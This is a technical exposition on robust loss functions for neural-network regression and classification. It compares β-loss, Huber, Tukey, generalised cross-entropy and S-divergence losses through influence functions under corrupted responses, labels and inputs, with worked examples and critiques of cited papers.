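The average of R² is the variance of the estimate relative to squared error, and it determines efficiency. *Distance-Based Estimation Methods for Models for Discrete and Mixed-Scale Data* states in general terms that estimators with bounded influence are not fully efficient when the model is correct. This is true for normal noise, where full efficiency requires R(s) = s, but for some other noise distributions the most efficient estimator already has bounded influence.

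A fair comparison requires the losses to have equal efficiency. Setting β to about 0.22 gives the β-loss 95 per cent efficiency, the same as the Huber and Tukey losses with their usual constants. Its largest residual factor is then 1.73, between Huber's 1.64 and Tukey's 1.77. Huber's is the lowest because, for normal noise, his loss minimises the variance for a given bound on the influence, which is Hampel's problem. For a residual of 10 standard deviations, however, Huber's factor is still 1.64, while that of the β-loss has fallen to about 0.0002. Comparing the losses by gross-error sensitivity alone would therefore favour Huber's and overlook the main advantage of a redescending loss.

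The efficiencies in the table assume far more observations than directions in which the data determine the weights, and many networks don't meet this condition. Ghosh and Jana tested several losses on clean simulated data, averaging over 1,000 data sets for each target function. For a rapidly oscillating function fitted with five hidden layers, the mean squared error on test data was 0.0126 with squared-error loss, 0.0138 with β = 0.5 and 0.0164 with β = 1. Most of each figure is the noise variance of 0.01. After subtracting it, the error with β = 1 is about 2.5 times the error with squared-error loss, whereas the efficiency of 65 per cent implies a ratio of 1.5.

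For a smooth surface made of three bumps, the order at small β was reversed. On clean data, the test error was 0.0048 with squared error and 0.0042 with the β-loss at β = 0.1, although in theory squared error can't be beaten there. The theory leaves out error from imperfect optimisation and from the network's inability to represent the target exactly, either of which could explain the difference. At β = 1 the test error rose to 0.0118, so a large β reduced accuracy in both cases.

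### The worst case for the β-loss is lowest at β = 0.5

For a given β, the residual factor peaks where the derivative of s · e^(−βs²/2) is zero. That derivative is (1 − βs²) · e^(−βs²/2), so the peak lies at s = 1/√β, and its height is

(1 + β)^(3/2) · e^(−1/2) / √β.

To find the β that makes this as small as possible, take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to β. The result is zero when

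3 / (2(1 + β)) = 1 / (2β),

which gives β = 0.5 and a peak of 1.58.

Raising β has two opposing effects. It moves the peak of the corrupted response's push closer to the fit, from 3.2 standard deviations at β = 0.1 to 1 at β = 1, so the push starts to shrink at a smaller residual. It also lowers the average curvature, because ordinary responses lose weight too and constrain the fit less. Above β = 0.5, the loss of curvature outweighs the weaker push at the peak, so the maximum influence rises. Distant responses still lose influence as β grows. At 3 standard deviations, the residual factor falls from 0.58 at β = 0.5 to 0.09 at β = 1.

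The best value also depends on how one measures the worst case. Ghosh and Basu point out that the ordinary gross-error sensitivity changes when the parameters are rescaled, so they also consider a self-standardised version, which measures the influence relative to the estimator's own sampling variability. Dividing the peak by the square root of the average of R² gives

(1 + 2β)^(3/4) · e^(−1/2) / √β,

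and this is smallest at β = 1, where it equals 1.38. An estimator with β = 1 varies more from sample to sample, so the same shift stands out less against its usual variation. For someone who cares about the size of the shift in a prediction, β = 0.5 remains the relevant minimum.

Ghosh and Jana recommend choosing β between 0 and 1 by cross-validation, using a prediction error that leaves out the largest errors. On three real data sets, the best of the five positive values they tried was 0.3 for aircraft noise, 0.5 for concrete strength and 0.3 for Boston house prices. They advise against values above 1 because these reduce efficiency.

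### The same curves in two small networks

Ghosh and Jana illustrate the β-loss with the S-shaped network described earlier and with a second network that replaces its sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with ReLU:

μ(x) = 2 + 1.5 · max(0, 1 + x).

This function is flat at 2 up to x = −1 and then rises in a straight line. Both networks use the same 50 inputs, from −10 to 20, and normal noise with σ = 0.1. Ghosh and Jana corrupt the response at the second or the 49th input and plot the influence on each weight and on the predictions as the corrupted response varies.

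At β = 0, the influence grows in proportion to the error, without limit. For β > 0, it rises to a peak and then falls back towards zero, sooner for larger β. The pattern is the same for both activation functions because they affect only the leverage factor.

To first order, a change in the ReLU network's weights can raise or lower the flat part and can independently shift and tilt the rising part. Fifteen inputs, including the second, lie on the flat part, so a corrupted response at the second input has a leverage of 1/15 on every prediction there and none on the rising part. The 49th input, near the end of the rising part, has a leverage of about 0.10 on its own prediction and about −0.05 at the opposite end of the rising part, so an error in its response tilts that part.

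If the second response is 3 instead of 2, it lies 10 standard deviations above the fit. To first order, this raises the flat part by 0.067 under squared error and by 0.0005 under the β-loss with β = 0.1. If the response is 2.3, the increases are 0.020 and 0.015, so the two losses differ much less.

The plots for the ReLU network's weights call for more caution than those for its predictions. Because of the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units, the data determine only three of the four directions in the weights, so the curves for individual weights depend on which solution one picks. The paper's gradient formula also has the output bias (2) where it should have the output weight (1.5). This error rescales one coordinate, which can change the curves for the weights but not the influence on predictions.

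### Each loss corresponds to a noise distribution

Mlotshwa, van Deventer and Bosman (2023) note in *Cauchy Loss Function* that choosing a loss amounts to assuming a noise distribution. Maximum likelihood uses the loss −log f, where f is the noise density. Normal noise gives squared error, Laplace noise gives absolute error, and Cauchy noise gives a log-square loss like Liano's. So whether maximum likelihood has unbounded influence depends on how quickly the density falls off in the tails.

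Ghosh and Jana show that, under maximum likelihood with log-concave noise, the influence of a response on the weights and predictions is bounded if and only if the noise has exponential tails, meaning that its density f(s) stays between two constant multiples of e^(−a|s|) for large |s|. The response affects the fit through the slope of −log f. Because log f is concave, this slope can only increase with s, so it either levels off or grows without limit. If it levels off, log f approaches a straight line and the density decays exponentially. For normal noise, the slope is s, which grows without limit.

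Logistic noise has a bell-shaped density much like the normal one but with exponential tails. Under this noise, maximum likelihood has a residual factor that levels off at 1.65, close to the limit for Huber's loss in the table. It is also fully efficient, so bounding the influence does not reduce efficiency here. The β-loss with β > 0 has bounded influence for every noise density that Ghosh and Jana allow, because the factor f^β shrinks at least exponentially while the slope of log f grows too slowly to compensate.

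The exponential-tail condition does not extend to noise with heavier tails. For example, the Cauchy log-density is not concave, and its slope falls back towards zero far from the centre. Maximum likelihood for Cauchy noise is therefore redescending, even though the tails are not exponential.

Liu (1993), in *Robust Parameter Estimation and Model Selection for Neural Network Regression*, modelled the noise as a mixture of normal distributions and derived a condition under which the resulting network is robust to corrupted responses. Influence under such a mixture is unbounded in theory, but an error of realistic size, such as 10 standard deviations, can move the fit less than it would under Huber's loss. Suppose the assumed noise has a standard deviation of 1 with probability 0.95 and of 10 with probability 0.05, while the clean noise is standard normal. The residual factor is then about 2.2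 at s = 3 and only 0.1 at s = 10, where the response almost certainly belongs to the wide component. Beyond that it grows in proportion to s again, reaching about 10 at s = 1,000.

### When the noise level is unknown

All these calculations take σ as known, but in practice it has to be estimated from the same data. The residual factors in the table stay valid to first order because normal noise is symmetric, but a corrupted response also distorts the estimate of σ.

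Under maximum likelihood with log-concave noise, the influence on σ is unbounded, even if the influence on the predictions is bounded. A response's influence on σ is proportional to |s| times the slope of −log f, minus 1, which for normal noise is the s² − 1 found earlier. For noise with exponential tails, the slope levels off, but its product with |s| still grows without limit. Using absolute error and estimating the noise level by maximum likelihood therefore protects the predictions but not the estimated noise level. This result again excludes Cauchy noise, whose slope shrinks fast enough to keep the product bounded.

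For the β-loss with normal noise, setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives

σ² = Σ wᵢrᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ − nβ/(1 + β)^(3/2)), with wᵢ = e^(−βrᵢ²/(2σ²)),

where rᵢ is the i-th residual. The power 3/2 is missing from the formula that Ghosh and Jana print, but they use a numerical optimiser rather than this formula in their experiments. A distant response has a weight near zero, so it drops out of both sums but still counts towards n. This makes the denominator too small and the estimate of σ slightly too large. In the limit, as the response moves infinitely far away, its influence on σ is

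(σ/n) · β(1 + β) / (2 + β²).

For β = 0.5, the influence of a distant corrupted response on the estimated noise level σ approaches σ/(3n) under the β-loss. At 10 standard deviations, the influence under maximum likelihood is 49.5σ/n, about 150 times as large, so the β-loss provides strong protection. However, it is redescending only for the predictions, because the influence on σ stays bounded but does not return to zero.

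Kobayashi (2025), in *A Unified Representation of Density-Power-Based Divergences Reducible to M-Estimation*, proved more generally that, within a broad family that includes the β-loss, only the γ-divergence makes the influence on every parameter fall to zero. For normal noise, the γ-divergence gives σ² = (1 + γ) · Σ wᵢrᵢ² / Σ wᵢ. The sample size n no longer appears, so a response with zero weight has no effect.

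The estimate of σ affects the predictions once the data contain more than one error. Suppose 8 per cent of the responses lie 10 standard deviations from the fit, half above and half below. The ordinary standard deviation of the residuals is then about three times the true σ, so a response 10 standard deviations off appears to be only 3.3 standard deviations off. Its residual factor rises from 0 to about 2.5 under Tukey's loss and from 1.64 to 4.0 under Huber's loss.

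A robust estimate of σ largely avoids this. One option is 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation of the residuals from their median, where the constant makes the result equal σ for normal noise. In the same example, it gives about 1.1 times the true value. Ghosh and Jana use it as a starting value for σ, but they compute it from the residuals of the untrained network. Those residuals also include everything the network has yet to learn, so the estimate can be far too large until training reduces it.

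The log-square loss usually has no such scale. *Robust incremental growing multi-experts network* recommends it as a parameter-free method, but without a scale, the result depends on the units of the response. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the chosen units, nearly all residuals fall in the quadratic part of the loss. A response 10 standard deviations off then has a residual factor of 6.8, compared with 0.40 in the table. If the standard deviation is 10, distant responses have almost no influence, but the efficiency on clean data drops to about 20 per cent.

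Ghosh and Jana's results on real data fit this explanation. They scaled the aircraft-noise responses to between 0 and 1, and the log-square loss and squared error then gave the same cross-validated error to three digits, while Huber's loss gave an error about 14 per cent lower. On the house prices, scaled the same way, the log-square loss did slightly worse than squared error.

### Different losses train to different weights

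The table compares losses at one fixed set of weights, but in practice training with each loss produces a different network. The difference is small when the model is correct and data is plentiful. Otherwise, the residual and the leverage factor depend on the training loss.

When noise is skewed, squared error and absolute error estimate different quantities. Suppose the responses at every input follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Squared error fits the mean, 1, while absolute error fits the median, about 0.69. A corrupted response of 4 therefore has a residual of 3 from the first fit and about 3.31 from the second. Even if the corrupted response has less influence on the median, the median isn't a better answer for someone who needs the mean.

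When a network is flexible enough to fit a corrupted response closely, switching the loss in the formula without retraining can hide the errors that a robust loss is meant to resist. Suppose a corrupted response lies 10 standard deviations from the correct function and has a leverage of 0.9 on its own prediction. Training with squared error moves that prediction by about 9 standard deviations, leaving a residual of about 1. Evaluating Tukey's ψ on this trained network would give a residual factor of 1.20, as for an ordinary response. The table gives 0 because its residuals are measured from the uncontaminated fit.

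Ghosh and Jana saw this masking in their real data. The outlying responses did not stand out in plots of the residuals after training with squared error, but they were easy to identify after training with the β-loss.

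## How do classification losses compare when one label is wrong?

If a network sorts photographs into ten classes, a given photograph can have only ten labels, nine of them wrong, so the influence function at that input takes at most ten values, all finite. Even the standard classification loss therefore has bounded influence at a fixed input, and we have to compare losses by how large the influence is.

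The network computes a score z_j for each of J classes, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_j = e^(z_j) / Σₖ e^(z_k).

The standard loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. This loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, but that alone does not give an absurd label unlimited influence, because a label affects the weights through the gradient of the loss, not its value. As the score of the recorded class rises, cross-entropy falls at the rate 1 − p, which never exceeds 1.

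### The alternatives to cross-entropy

Absolute error adds up the differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, where the label counts as 1 for the recorded class and 0 for all others. The sum is 2 − 2p. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a family that runs from cross-entropy to absolute error:

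(1 − p^q) / q, with 0 < q ≤ 1.

As q approaches 0, this generalised cross-entropy becomes −log p. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is half the absolute error.

The β-loss for class labels, up to constants, is

(1 − p^β)/β + Σⱼ pⱼ^(1+β)/(1 + β).

The first part is generalised cross-entropy with q = β. The second part doesn't depend on the recorded label, but it greatly affects what the network learns. At β = 1, the whole expression is half the squared distance between the probabilities and the label, plus a constant.

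Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, a companion to their work on regression, train classifiers with a larger family, the S-divergences. These have two parameters, β and λ, which enter through A = 1 + λ(1 − β) and B = β − λ(1 − β), both positive. The loss is

(1/A) · [Σⱼ pⱼ^(1+β) − ((1 + β)/B) · p^B] + constant.

Up to a constant factor, setting λ = 0 gives the β-loss and setting β = 0 gives generalised cross-entropy with q = −λ.

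### How much weight an unlikely label receives

The gradient of cross-entropy in the network's weights is −∇log p. Differentiating generalised cross-entropy gives −p^(q−1)∇p, and since ∇p = p∇log p, this equals

−p^q ∇log p.

Generalised cross-entropy multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by p^q, where p is the probability the model gives to the label. For absolute error, the multiplier is p, apart from a factor of 2. For the part of the gradient that depends on the label, the multiplier is p^β in the β-loss and p^B in the S-divergence loss. The table shows these multipliers for p = 0.01.

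| Loss | Weight | Value at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 1 |
| β-loss, β = 0.1 (label term) | p^0.1 | 0.63 |
| β-loss, β = 0.5 (label term) | p^0.5 | 0.10 |
| S-divergence, β = 0.1, λ = −0.5 (label term) | p^0.55 | 0.079 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | p^0.7 | 0.040 |
| Absolute error | p | 0.01 |

Generalised cross-entropy gives little weight to very improbable labels, much as a redescending loss does to distant responses. If the model assigns probability p to the recorded class, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's score has magnitude (1 − p)p^q. For q = 0.7, this magnitude is largest at p = 0.41 and falls to zero as p approaches zero, whereas under cross-entropy it rises to 1.

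Zhang and Sabuncu also propose a truncated version that is constant when p is at or below a threshold k, so such labels have no gradient. With k = 0.5, this would discard most of the data at the start of training, when the untrained network gives most correct labels a low probability too. They therefore alternate between updating the weights and choosing which examples to keep.

The untruncated losses have a milder form of the same problem. An untrained network with 100 classes gives every label a probability of about 0.01. Once some examples' labels reach a probability of 0.5, absolute error gives those examples 50 times the weight of those still at 0.01, so the network learns little from the hard examples. Zhang and Sabuncu tested this on clean data from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With absolute error, test accuracy peaked at 38.29 per cent in 2,000 passes through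 the data, whereas with cross-entropy it reached 39.92 per cent after seven passes.

Jana and Ghosh saw a similar failure on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, again with clean labels. Absolute error reached 10 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing, while generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 reached 56 per cent, the β-loss with β = 0.1 reached 67 per cent and cross-entropy reached 68 per cent. Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019) analyse generalised cross-entropy in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification* under the name α-loss, with α = 1/(1 − q). For logistic regression, they show that the expected loss is convex when α is at most 1, and find that it becomes less convex, and so harder to minimise, as α rises above 1.

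### A classifier with one free probability

The β-loss does not necessarily reduce the influence of a wrong label, although the weights in the table suggest that it should. The simplest possible classifier is a counterexample.

Suppose there is one input and two classes, with true shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the classifier can output any probability p₁ for the first class. If contaminated labels, all of the rarer class, make up a share ε of the data, the first class's share falls to 0.9(1 − ε).

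Cross-entropy and the β-loss, for every β, both fit p₁ to the share of class 1 in the data, so p₁ = 0.9(1 − ε) and the influence is −0.9.

Generalised cross-entropy behaves differently. If s is the first class's share of the data, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

p₁ / (1 − p₁) = (s / (1 − s))^α, with α = 1/(1 − q).

For q = 0.7, α is 3.33, and odds of 9 to 1 in the data become about 1,516 to 1 in the fit, a probability of 0.9993. A probability this close to 1 changes little when the odds change, so the influence is only −0.022.

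Under absolute error, the average loss is linear in p₁, so the minimum lies at an endpoint. As long as the first class has more than half of the labels, the fit is p₁ = 1 and the influence is zero. Once ε exceeds 4/9, however, the first class loses its majority and the fit jumps from 1 to 0.

| Loss | Fitted p₁ | Influence on p₁ | Influence on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.900 | −0.90 | −10 |
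| β-loss, any β > 0 | 0.900 | −0.90 | −10 |
| S-divergence, β = 0.1, λ = −0.5 | 0.980 | −0.36 | −18 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.5 | 0.988 | −0.24 | −20 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.9993 | −0.022 | −33 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 0 | undefined |

### Why losses that recover the true probabilities agree

Cross-entropy and the β-loss tie because any loss that recovers the true share, whatever that share is, has the same influence. Suppose contamination lowers the share in the data from 0.9 to 0.9(1 − ε). A clean population with a share of 0.9(1 − ε) would look exactly the same, so the loss must return 0.9(1 − ε), and its influence is −0.9. *Being Properly Improper* (Sypherd, Nock and Sankar, 2021) makes the same point about "proper" losses, those whose average is smallest at the true probability. Training with them on corrupted data leads to the corrupted probabilities.

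*Robust fitting of the binomial model* (Ruckstuhl and Welsh, 2001) found the corresponding result in classical statistics. When each observation is the number of successes in m trials, no estimator is more robust than maximum likelihood for m = 1, but some are for m > 1. With m = 1 there are two outcomes and one free probability, so the model fits every possible data distribution perfectly and none looks contaminated. With m = 10 there are eleven outcomes but still only one free probability, so the data can depart visibly from the model, for example by containing too many zeros.

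The β-loss gives an unlikely label less weight than cross-entropy does, yet it leads to the same fitted probability because its second term also reduces the influence of likely labels. Suppose the model gives the two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the log-odds has magnitude 0.99 for a label of the unlikely class and 0.01, in the opposite direction, for a label of the likely class, so 99 likely labels balance one unlikely label. Under the β-loss with β = 0.5, the magnitudes are 0.108 and 0.00109, and the ratio is still 99. Under generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7, they are 0.0394 and 0.0099, so four likely labels are enough to balance one unlikely label, and the fitted probability reaches 0.99 when the likely class makes up only 80 per cent of the data.

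### When distorted probabilities are acceptable

In this example, the wrong label has little influence under generalised cross-entropy, but the predicted probability is 0.9993 for an event whose true probability is 0.9. This error doesn't matter here to someone who needs only the predicted class, because neither absolute error nor generalised cross-entropy changes which of the two classes is more probable. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, warn that losses of the absolute-error type are unsuitable where confidence matters, for example if a classifier should withhold a prediction when its confidence is low.

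A bounded loss doesn't have to distort probabilities. The "savage" loss, for example, is bounded and recovers the true probabilities. For two classes, it is the β-loss at β = 1, up to scale.

The distortion also does little harm when the clean labels are almost certain, as in photographs of recognisable objects. Suppose the true class has a probability close to 1, and 10 per cent of all labels then change at random to one of nine other classes. Cross-entropy fits a probability of about 0.9 for the true class, while generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 fits one within about 0.000004 of 1, which is closer to the truth. When the label is an uncertain medical outcome, the same exaggeration makes the model overconfident.

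One could try to choose q so that the exaggeration exactly undoes the corruption. Sypherd and colleagues show that this is always possible at a single input, provided that neither the clean nor the corrupted probability is one half and that α may be negative. The required α is the clean log-odds divided by the corrupted log-odds, which varies from input to input. If one label in ten flips between two classes, a clean probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82, and undoing this requires q = 0.31. A clean probability of 0.99 becomes 0.892 and requires q = 0.54. No single q corrects both, and computing either value requires knowing the corruption rate.

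### The S-divergence losses mix both kinds

In the S-divergence family, the β-loss recovers the true probabilities but generalised cross-entropy doesn't. Jana and Ghosh state that all the divergences they consider recover the true probabilities when the network can represent them. This is correct for the divergence between the true label distribution and the model, but training averages the loss over individual labels, which gives a different function unless λ = 0 or β = 1.

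The difference arises because the divergence raises the true probabilities to a power A. A single label is 0 or 1, and raising it to a power changes nothing, so averaging over labels gives the true probability rather than that probability raised to the power A. For example, the Hellinger distance (β = 0, λ = −0.5) returns 0.9 when fitted directly to the shares of 0.9 and 0.1. When applied to one label at a time, it is generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.5 and returns 0.988.

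Jana and Ghosh recommend β between 0 and 0.1 and λ between −1 and −0.5, but these settings distort the fitted probability considerably. With β = 0.1 and λ = −0.5, the single-probability classifier fits 0.980 instead of 0.9. With λ = −1, it fits a value within about one ten-millionth of 1. Some of the robustness seen with these settings in experiments may therefore have the same source as the robustness of generalised cross-entropy.

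Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, aim to show that classifiers trained with S-divergences approach the correct probabilities even when the optimal weights are not unique. However, their main theorem is stated for the two-class log-likelihood (cross-entropy). Extending the argument to S-divergences with λ ≠ 0 would prove only convergence to whatever minimises the average loss, which in general isn't the true probability.

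The Hellinger distance improves robustness without distortion when there are repeated counts and a restrictive model. *Robust Estimation and Inference for Categorical Data* (Welz, 2024) studies a class of estimators that give less weight to categories whose observed frequency differs from the model's prediction. If the weighting function is smooth, these estimators all have the same influence function as maximum likelihood. Welz simulated 1,000 counts from a Poisson distribution with mean 4.2 and replaced up to 30 per cent of them with zeros. At 30 per cent, the Hellinger estimate was about 0.7 too low, while maximum likelihood, which takes the average, would be about 1.26 too low.

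### Weights shared across inputs

Real classifiers use the same weights to predict at many inputs, rather than fitting a separate probability to each, so a wrong label at one input can change the predicted probabilities at others. In *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, Victoria-Feser (2002) found that maximum likelihood for logistic regression can give misleading results when some responses are misclassified, even though it can't be improved on for estimating a single yes-or-no probability.

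For two classes, write y = 1 for the first class and y = 0 for the second, and let pᵢ be the true probability of the first class at input xᵢ. If gⱼ is the gradient of the log-odds at xⱼ and the model is correct, the influence of a label y at xᵢ under cross-entropy is

influence on the log-odds at x = (y − pᵢ) · g(x)ᵀA⁺gᵢ, with A = Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) gⱼgⱼᵀ.

This is again a residual factor times a leverage factor. The residual y − pᵢ lies between −1 and 1, but the leverage can still be large because inputs the classifier is confident about have a small pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) and so do little to constrain the weights.

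The β-loss multiplies the gradient at each input by

w(p) = p^β(1 − p) + (1 − p)^β p,

which is the same for both labels. With a single free probability, w appears in both the push and the curvature and cancels. With shared weights, it reduces the importance of inputs where the model is confident relative to those where it is unsure, and a wrong label at a confident input loses influence.

A logistic regression with a single weight θ and log-odds θx is enough to show the effect. The true weight is 1 and the inputs are 1 and 5, so the true probabilities of the first class are 0.73 and 0.993. A wrong label here means that the second class is recorded, which happens at the chosen input with probability ε. The table gives the influence on the predicted probability at x = 1.

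| Loss | Fitted probability at x = 1 | Wrong label at x = 5 | Wrong label at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.73 | −2.69 | −0.40 |
| β-loss, β = 0.5 | 0.73 | −0.64 | −0.65 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.97 | −0.0002 | −0.41 |

Under cross-entropy, the wrong label at x = 5 has an influence of −2.69 on the predicted probability at x = 1. If the probability at each input were fitted separately, no influence could be larger than 1 in size. If the label at x = 5 is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the predicted fall in the probability at x = 1 is 0.027. Refitting the model gives a fall of 0.024.

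Compared with cross-entropy, the β-loss cuts the influence of a wrong label at x = 5 to about a quarter but increases the influence of one at x = 1 by about 64 per cent, the same trade-off as in regression. The fitted probabilities remain correct. Generalised cross-entropy almost eliminates the influence of the label at x = 5, but it fits a weight of 3.33 instead of 1, so the probability at x = 1 is wrong even without contamination. Absolute error has no best weight, because raising θ always reduces the average loss.

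Shared weights no longer protect against a wrong label if the network can memorise every label. In most training sets each photograph appears once, with one label. A network flexible enough to fit each label separately minimises every loss in this comparison by giving the recorded label a probability of 1, even when that label is wrong. A robust loss can then help only if training stops before reaching that minimum.

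### Small changes in probability can be large changes in log-odds

The ranking in the single-probability example reverses on the log-odds scale, where generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 has an influence of −33 and cross-entropy has an influence of −10.

A small change in p₁ changes the log-odds by that amount divided by p₁(1 − p₁). The divisor is 0.09 at p₁ = 0.9 but about 0.0007 at 0.9993, where a tiny change in probability therefore produces a large change in log-odds. Under generalised cross-entropy, the fitted log-odds are α times the log-odds in the data, so a wrong label influences them α times as much as under cross-entropy. With 1 per cent contamination, the fitted odds fall by 9 per cent under cross-entropy, from 9 to 8.2, and by 27 per cent under generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7, from 1,516 to about 1,100.

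Cross-entropy can also have a large influence on this scale. When the rarer class has a true share r, contamination by its label changes the log-odds of the more common class at the rate −1/r, which grows in magnitude without limit as r shrinks. If r and the contamination are both 0.001, the fitted probability of the rare class roughly doubles. This hardly matters for choosing the more likely class, but an insurer who prices a rare loss from this probability would charge about twice as much. The linear approximation is also poor here, since it predicts a change of −1 in the log-odds and the actual change is −0.69.

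### A bound for random label noise

For corrupted inputs, Jana and Ghosh derive an influence function, but for wrong labels they prove a different kind of result. They assume that each label is wrong with probability η and that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other J − 1 classes. Let R be the expected loss on clean labels. The expected loss on noisy labels is then

(1 − Jη/(J − 1)) · R + (η/(J − 1)) · T,

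where T is the expected sum of the losses that all J possible labels would give. For absolute error, this sum is always 2J − 2. A constant doesn't affect where the minimum lies, so noisy and clean labels lead to the same best classifier as long as η is below 1 − 1/J. For the S-divergence losses, T varies, but only within fixed limits. Jana and Ghosh use those limits to show that the classifier trained on noisy labels has a clean expected loss at most

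η/(J − 1 − Jη) · (1/A) · [J − J^(1−β) + ((1 + β)/B) · |1 − J^(1−B)|]

above the best achievable. At β = 0, this is the bound that Zhang and Sabuncu had proved for generalised cross-entropy, apart from the factor 1/A.

With ten classes and 10 per cent noise, the bound for the β-loss is 0.98 at β = 0.1, 0.17 at β = 0.5 and 0.11 at β = 1. Jana and Ghosh interpret the decrease as greater tolerance to noise, but the range of the loss (its largest possible value minus its smallest) also shrinks, from 11 to 3 to 2. The bound is about 9, 5.6 and 5.6 per cent of that range, so the apparent gain from β = 0.5 to β = 1 comes entirely from the change of scale.

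The bound limits the increase in expected loss, whereas an influence function gives the rate at which a prediction moves. Suppose the clean labels are certain and the network can fit any probabilities. With 10 per cent noise, a network trained with the β-loss at β = 0.5 gives the true class a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, as does one trained with cross-entropy. The expected β-loss rises by only 0.018, well within the bound of 0.17, although the prediction has moved by ten percentage points.

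Letting η shrink doesn't recover the influence function from the bound. The bound falls in proportion to η, while the actual increase in loss typically falls with η², because the clean loss has zero gradient at its minimum. For cross-entropy the bound is infinite, since −log p has no upper limit, yet the influence of any one label at a fixed input is finite. Gross-error sensitivity measures the effect of the most harmful label at the most harmful input, but the bound doesn't isolate that case, because the theorem assumes noise spread evenly over the wrong classes.

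## What changes when the inputs of the observation are corrupted?

A wrong input changes both the residual and the leverage of an observation. Suppose someone types a floor area of 90 square metres as 900 but records the price correctly. The residual is large because the recorded price is far below what the network would predict for a house of 900 square metres. The leverage changes because it depends on the gradient of the network's output, which is now evaluated at 900 instead of 90. The influence of a wrong input can therefore be unbounded even when the loss bounds the residual factor.

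For an observation (t, x*) with the same weight as one training observation, the first-order change in the prediction at x is

R(t) · h(x, x*), with h(x, x*) = g(x)ᵀA⁺g(x*).

This is the earlier formula, except that x* need not be a training input. If the corrupted observation replaces a correct one, we subtract the correct observation's contribution, as *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) does for changes to a training input.

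A simple test is the line μ = θx with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and responses 2, 4 and 6. The true slope is 2 and A is 14, as before. If someone types the input 3 as 3.1, the residual there becomes −0.2, and under squared error the predicted change in the slope is −0.2 · 3.1/14 ≈ −0.044. The actual change after refitting is −0.042.

### Leverage at old and new inputs

A training input's leverage on its own prediction never exceeds 1, because its gradient contributes to A and so raises the curvature that limits the change. A new input contributes nothing to A, so its leverage can exceed 1. For the line, this leverage is x*²/14, which is 64 for x* = 30 and 6,429 for x* = 300. These values hold only for an infinitesimal share of contamination. Once the new observation has full weight in the training set, a leverage of h becomes h/(1 + h), or about 0.98 for x* = 30, and the line nearly passes through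 the corrupted observation.

The derivative may not exist if the gradient at the new input lies outside the span of the training gradients. In the earlier network μ = θ₁ max(0, x) + θ₂ max(0, x − 5), the training inputs 1, 2 and 3 left θ₂ undetermined. If we add an observation at x = 6 with any positive weight, the best θ₂ fits the new response exactly. Changing the loss doesn't help, because all the regression losses compared earlier are smallest at a residual of zero. Networks with more weights than observations usually have this problem at new inputs.

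### Bounded gradients of the loss are not enough

According to *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks* (2022), contaminated responses and contaminated predictors are fundamentally different because of leverage. A loss with a bounded gradient may be able to handle contaminated responses, but contaminated predictors require a bounded loss whose gradient falls back to zero for large residuals.

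To see why, suppose someone types the input 3 as 4, 30 or 300 in the line example and leaves the response at 6. The residuals are then −2, −54 and −594. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, the formulas give the following changes in the slope. The last column gives the slope that minimizes total loss when the data contain 30 instead of 3.

| Loss | Change for 4 | Change for 30 | Change for 300 | Refitted slope for 30 |
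|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −0.57 | −116 | −12,729 | 0.21 |
| Huber, c = 1.345 | −0.47 | −3.5 | −35 | 0.20 |
| Log-square | −0.39 | −0.16 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| β-loss, β = 0.5 | −0.39 | about 0 | about 0 | 2.00 |

Huber's loss limits the residual factor, but the input multiplies that factor, so the influence grows in proportion to the input. After refitting, Huber's loss does no better than squared error, because the corrupted observation can contribute up to 30c to the gradient for the slope, while the two correct ones together can contribute at most (1 + 2)c. This is also why convex losses have a breakdown point of zero when inputs can be wrong.

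The log-square loss has a redescending gradient but no upper limit. Its influence function predicts a change of only −0.16, yet its total loss is lowest near a slope of 0.20, because a residual of −54 still adds more loss than misfitting the other two observations. The β-loss is bounded, so minimizing it can leave the corrupted observation unfitted. But it also has a local minimum near 0.20, and gradient descent from a slope of zero ends there.

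Even the β-loss has an infinite gross-error sensitivity for this line if both the input and the response can be corrupted. If the response lies about 1.4 standard deviations above the fit, where the residual factor peaks at 1.58, the first-order change in the slope is 1.58 · x*/14. This is about 34 for x* = 300 and grows without limit as x* increases. In practice, the observation at x* = 300 is almost harmless. A line passing exactly through it has a slope of 2.005, so even fitting it perfectly would move the slope by only 0.005. An infinite gross-error sensitivity over all inputs is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't measure how much damage one observation can do.

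### Which networks have bounded gradients?

Ghosh and Jana add the condition that the network's gradients ∇μ(xᵢ, θ) stay below a common limit, which gives a single bound on the influence under the β-loss for all training inputs rather than a separate bound for each. Any finite training set meets this condition because it has only finitely many gradients. If inputs can lie anywhere, whether the condition holds depends on the architecture.

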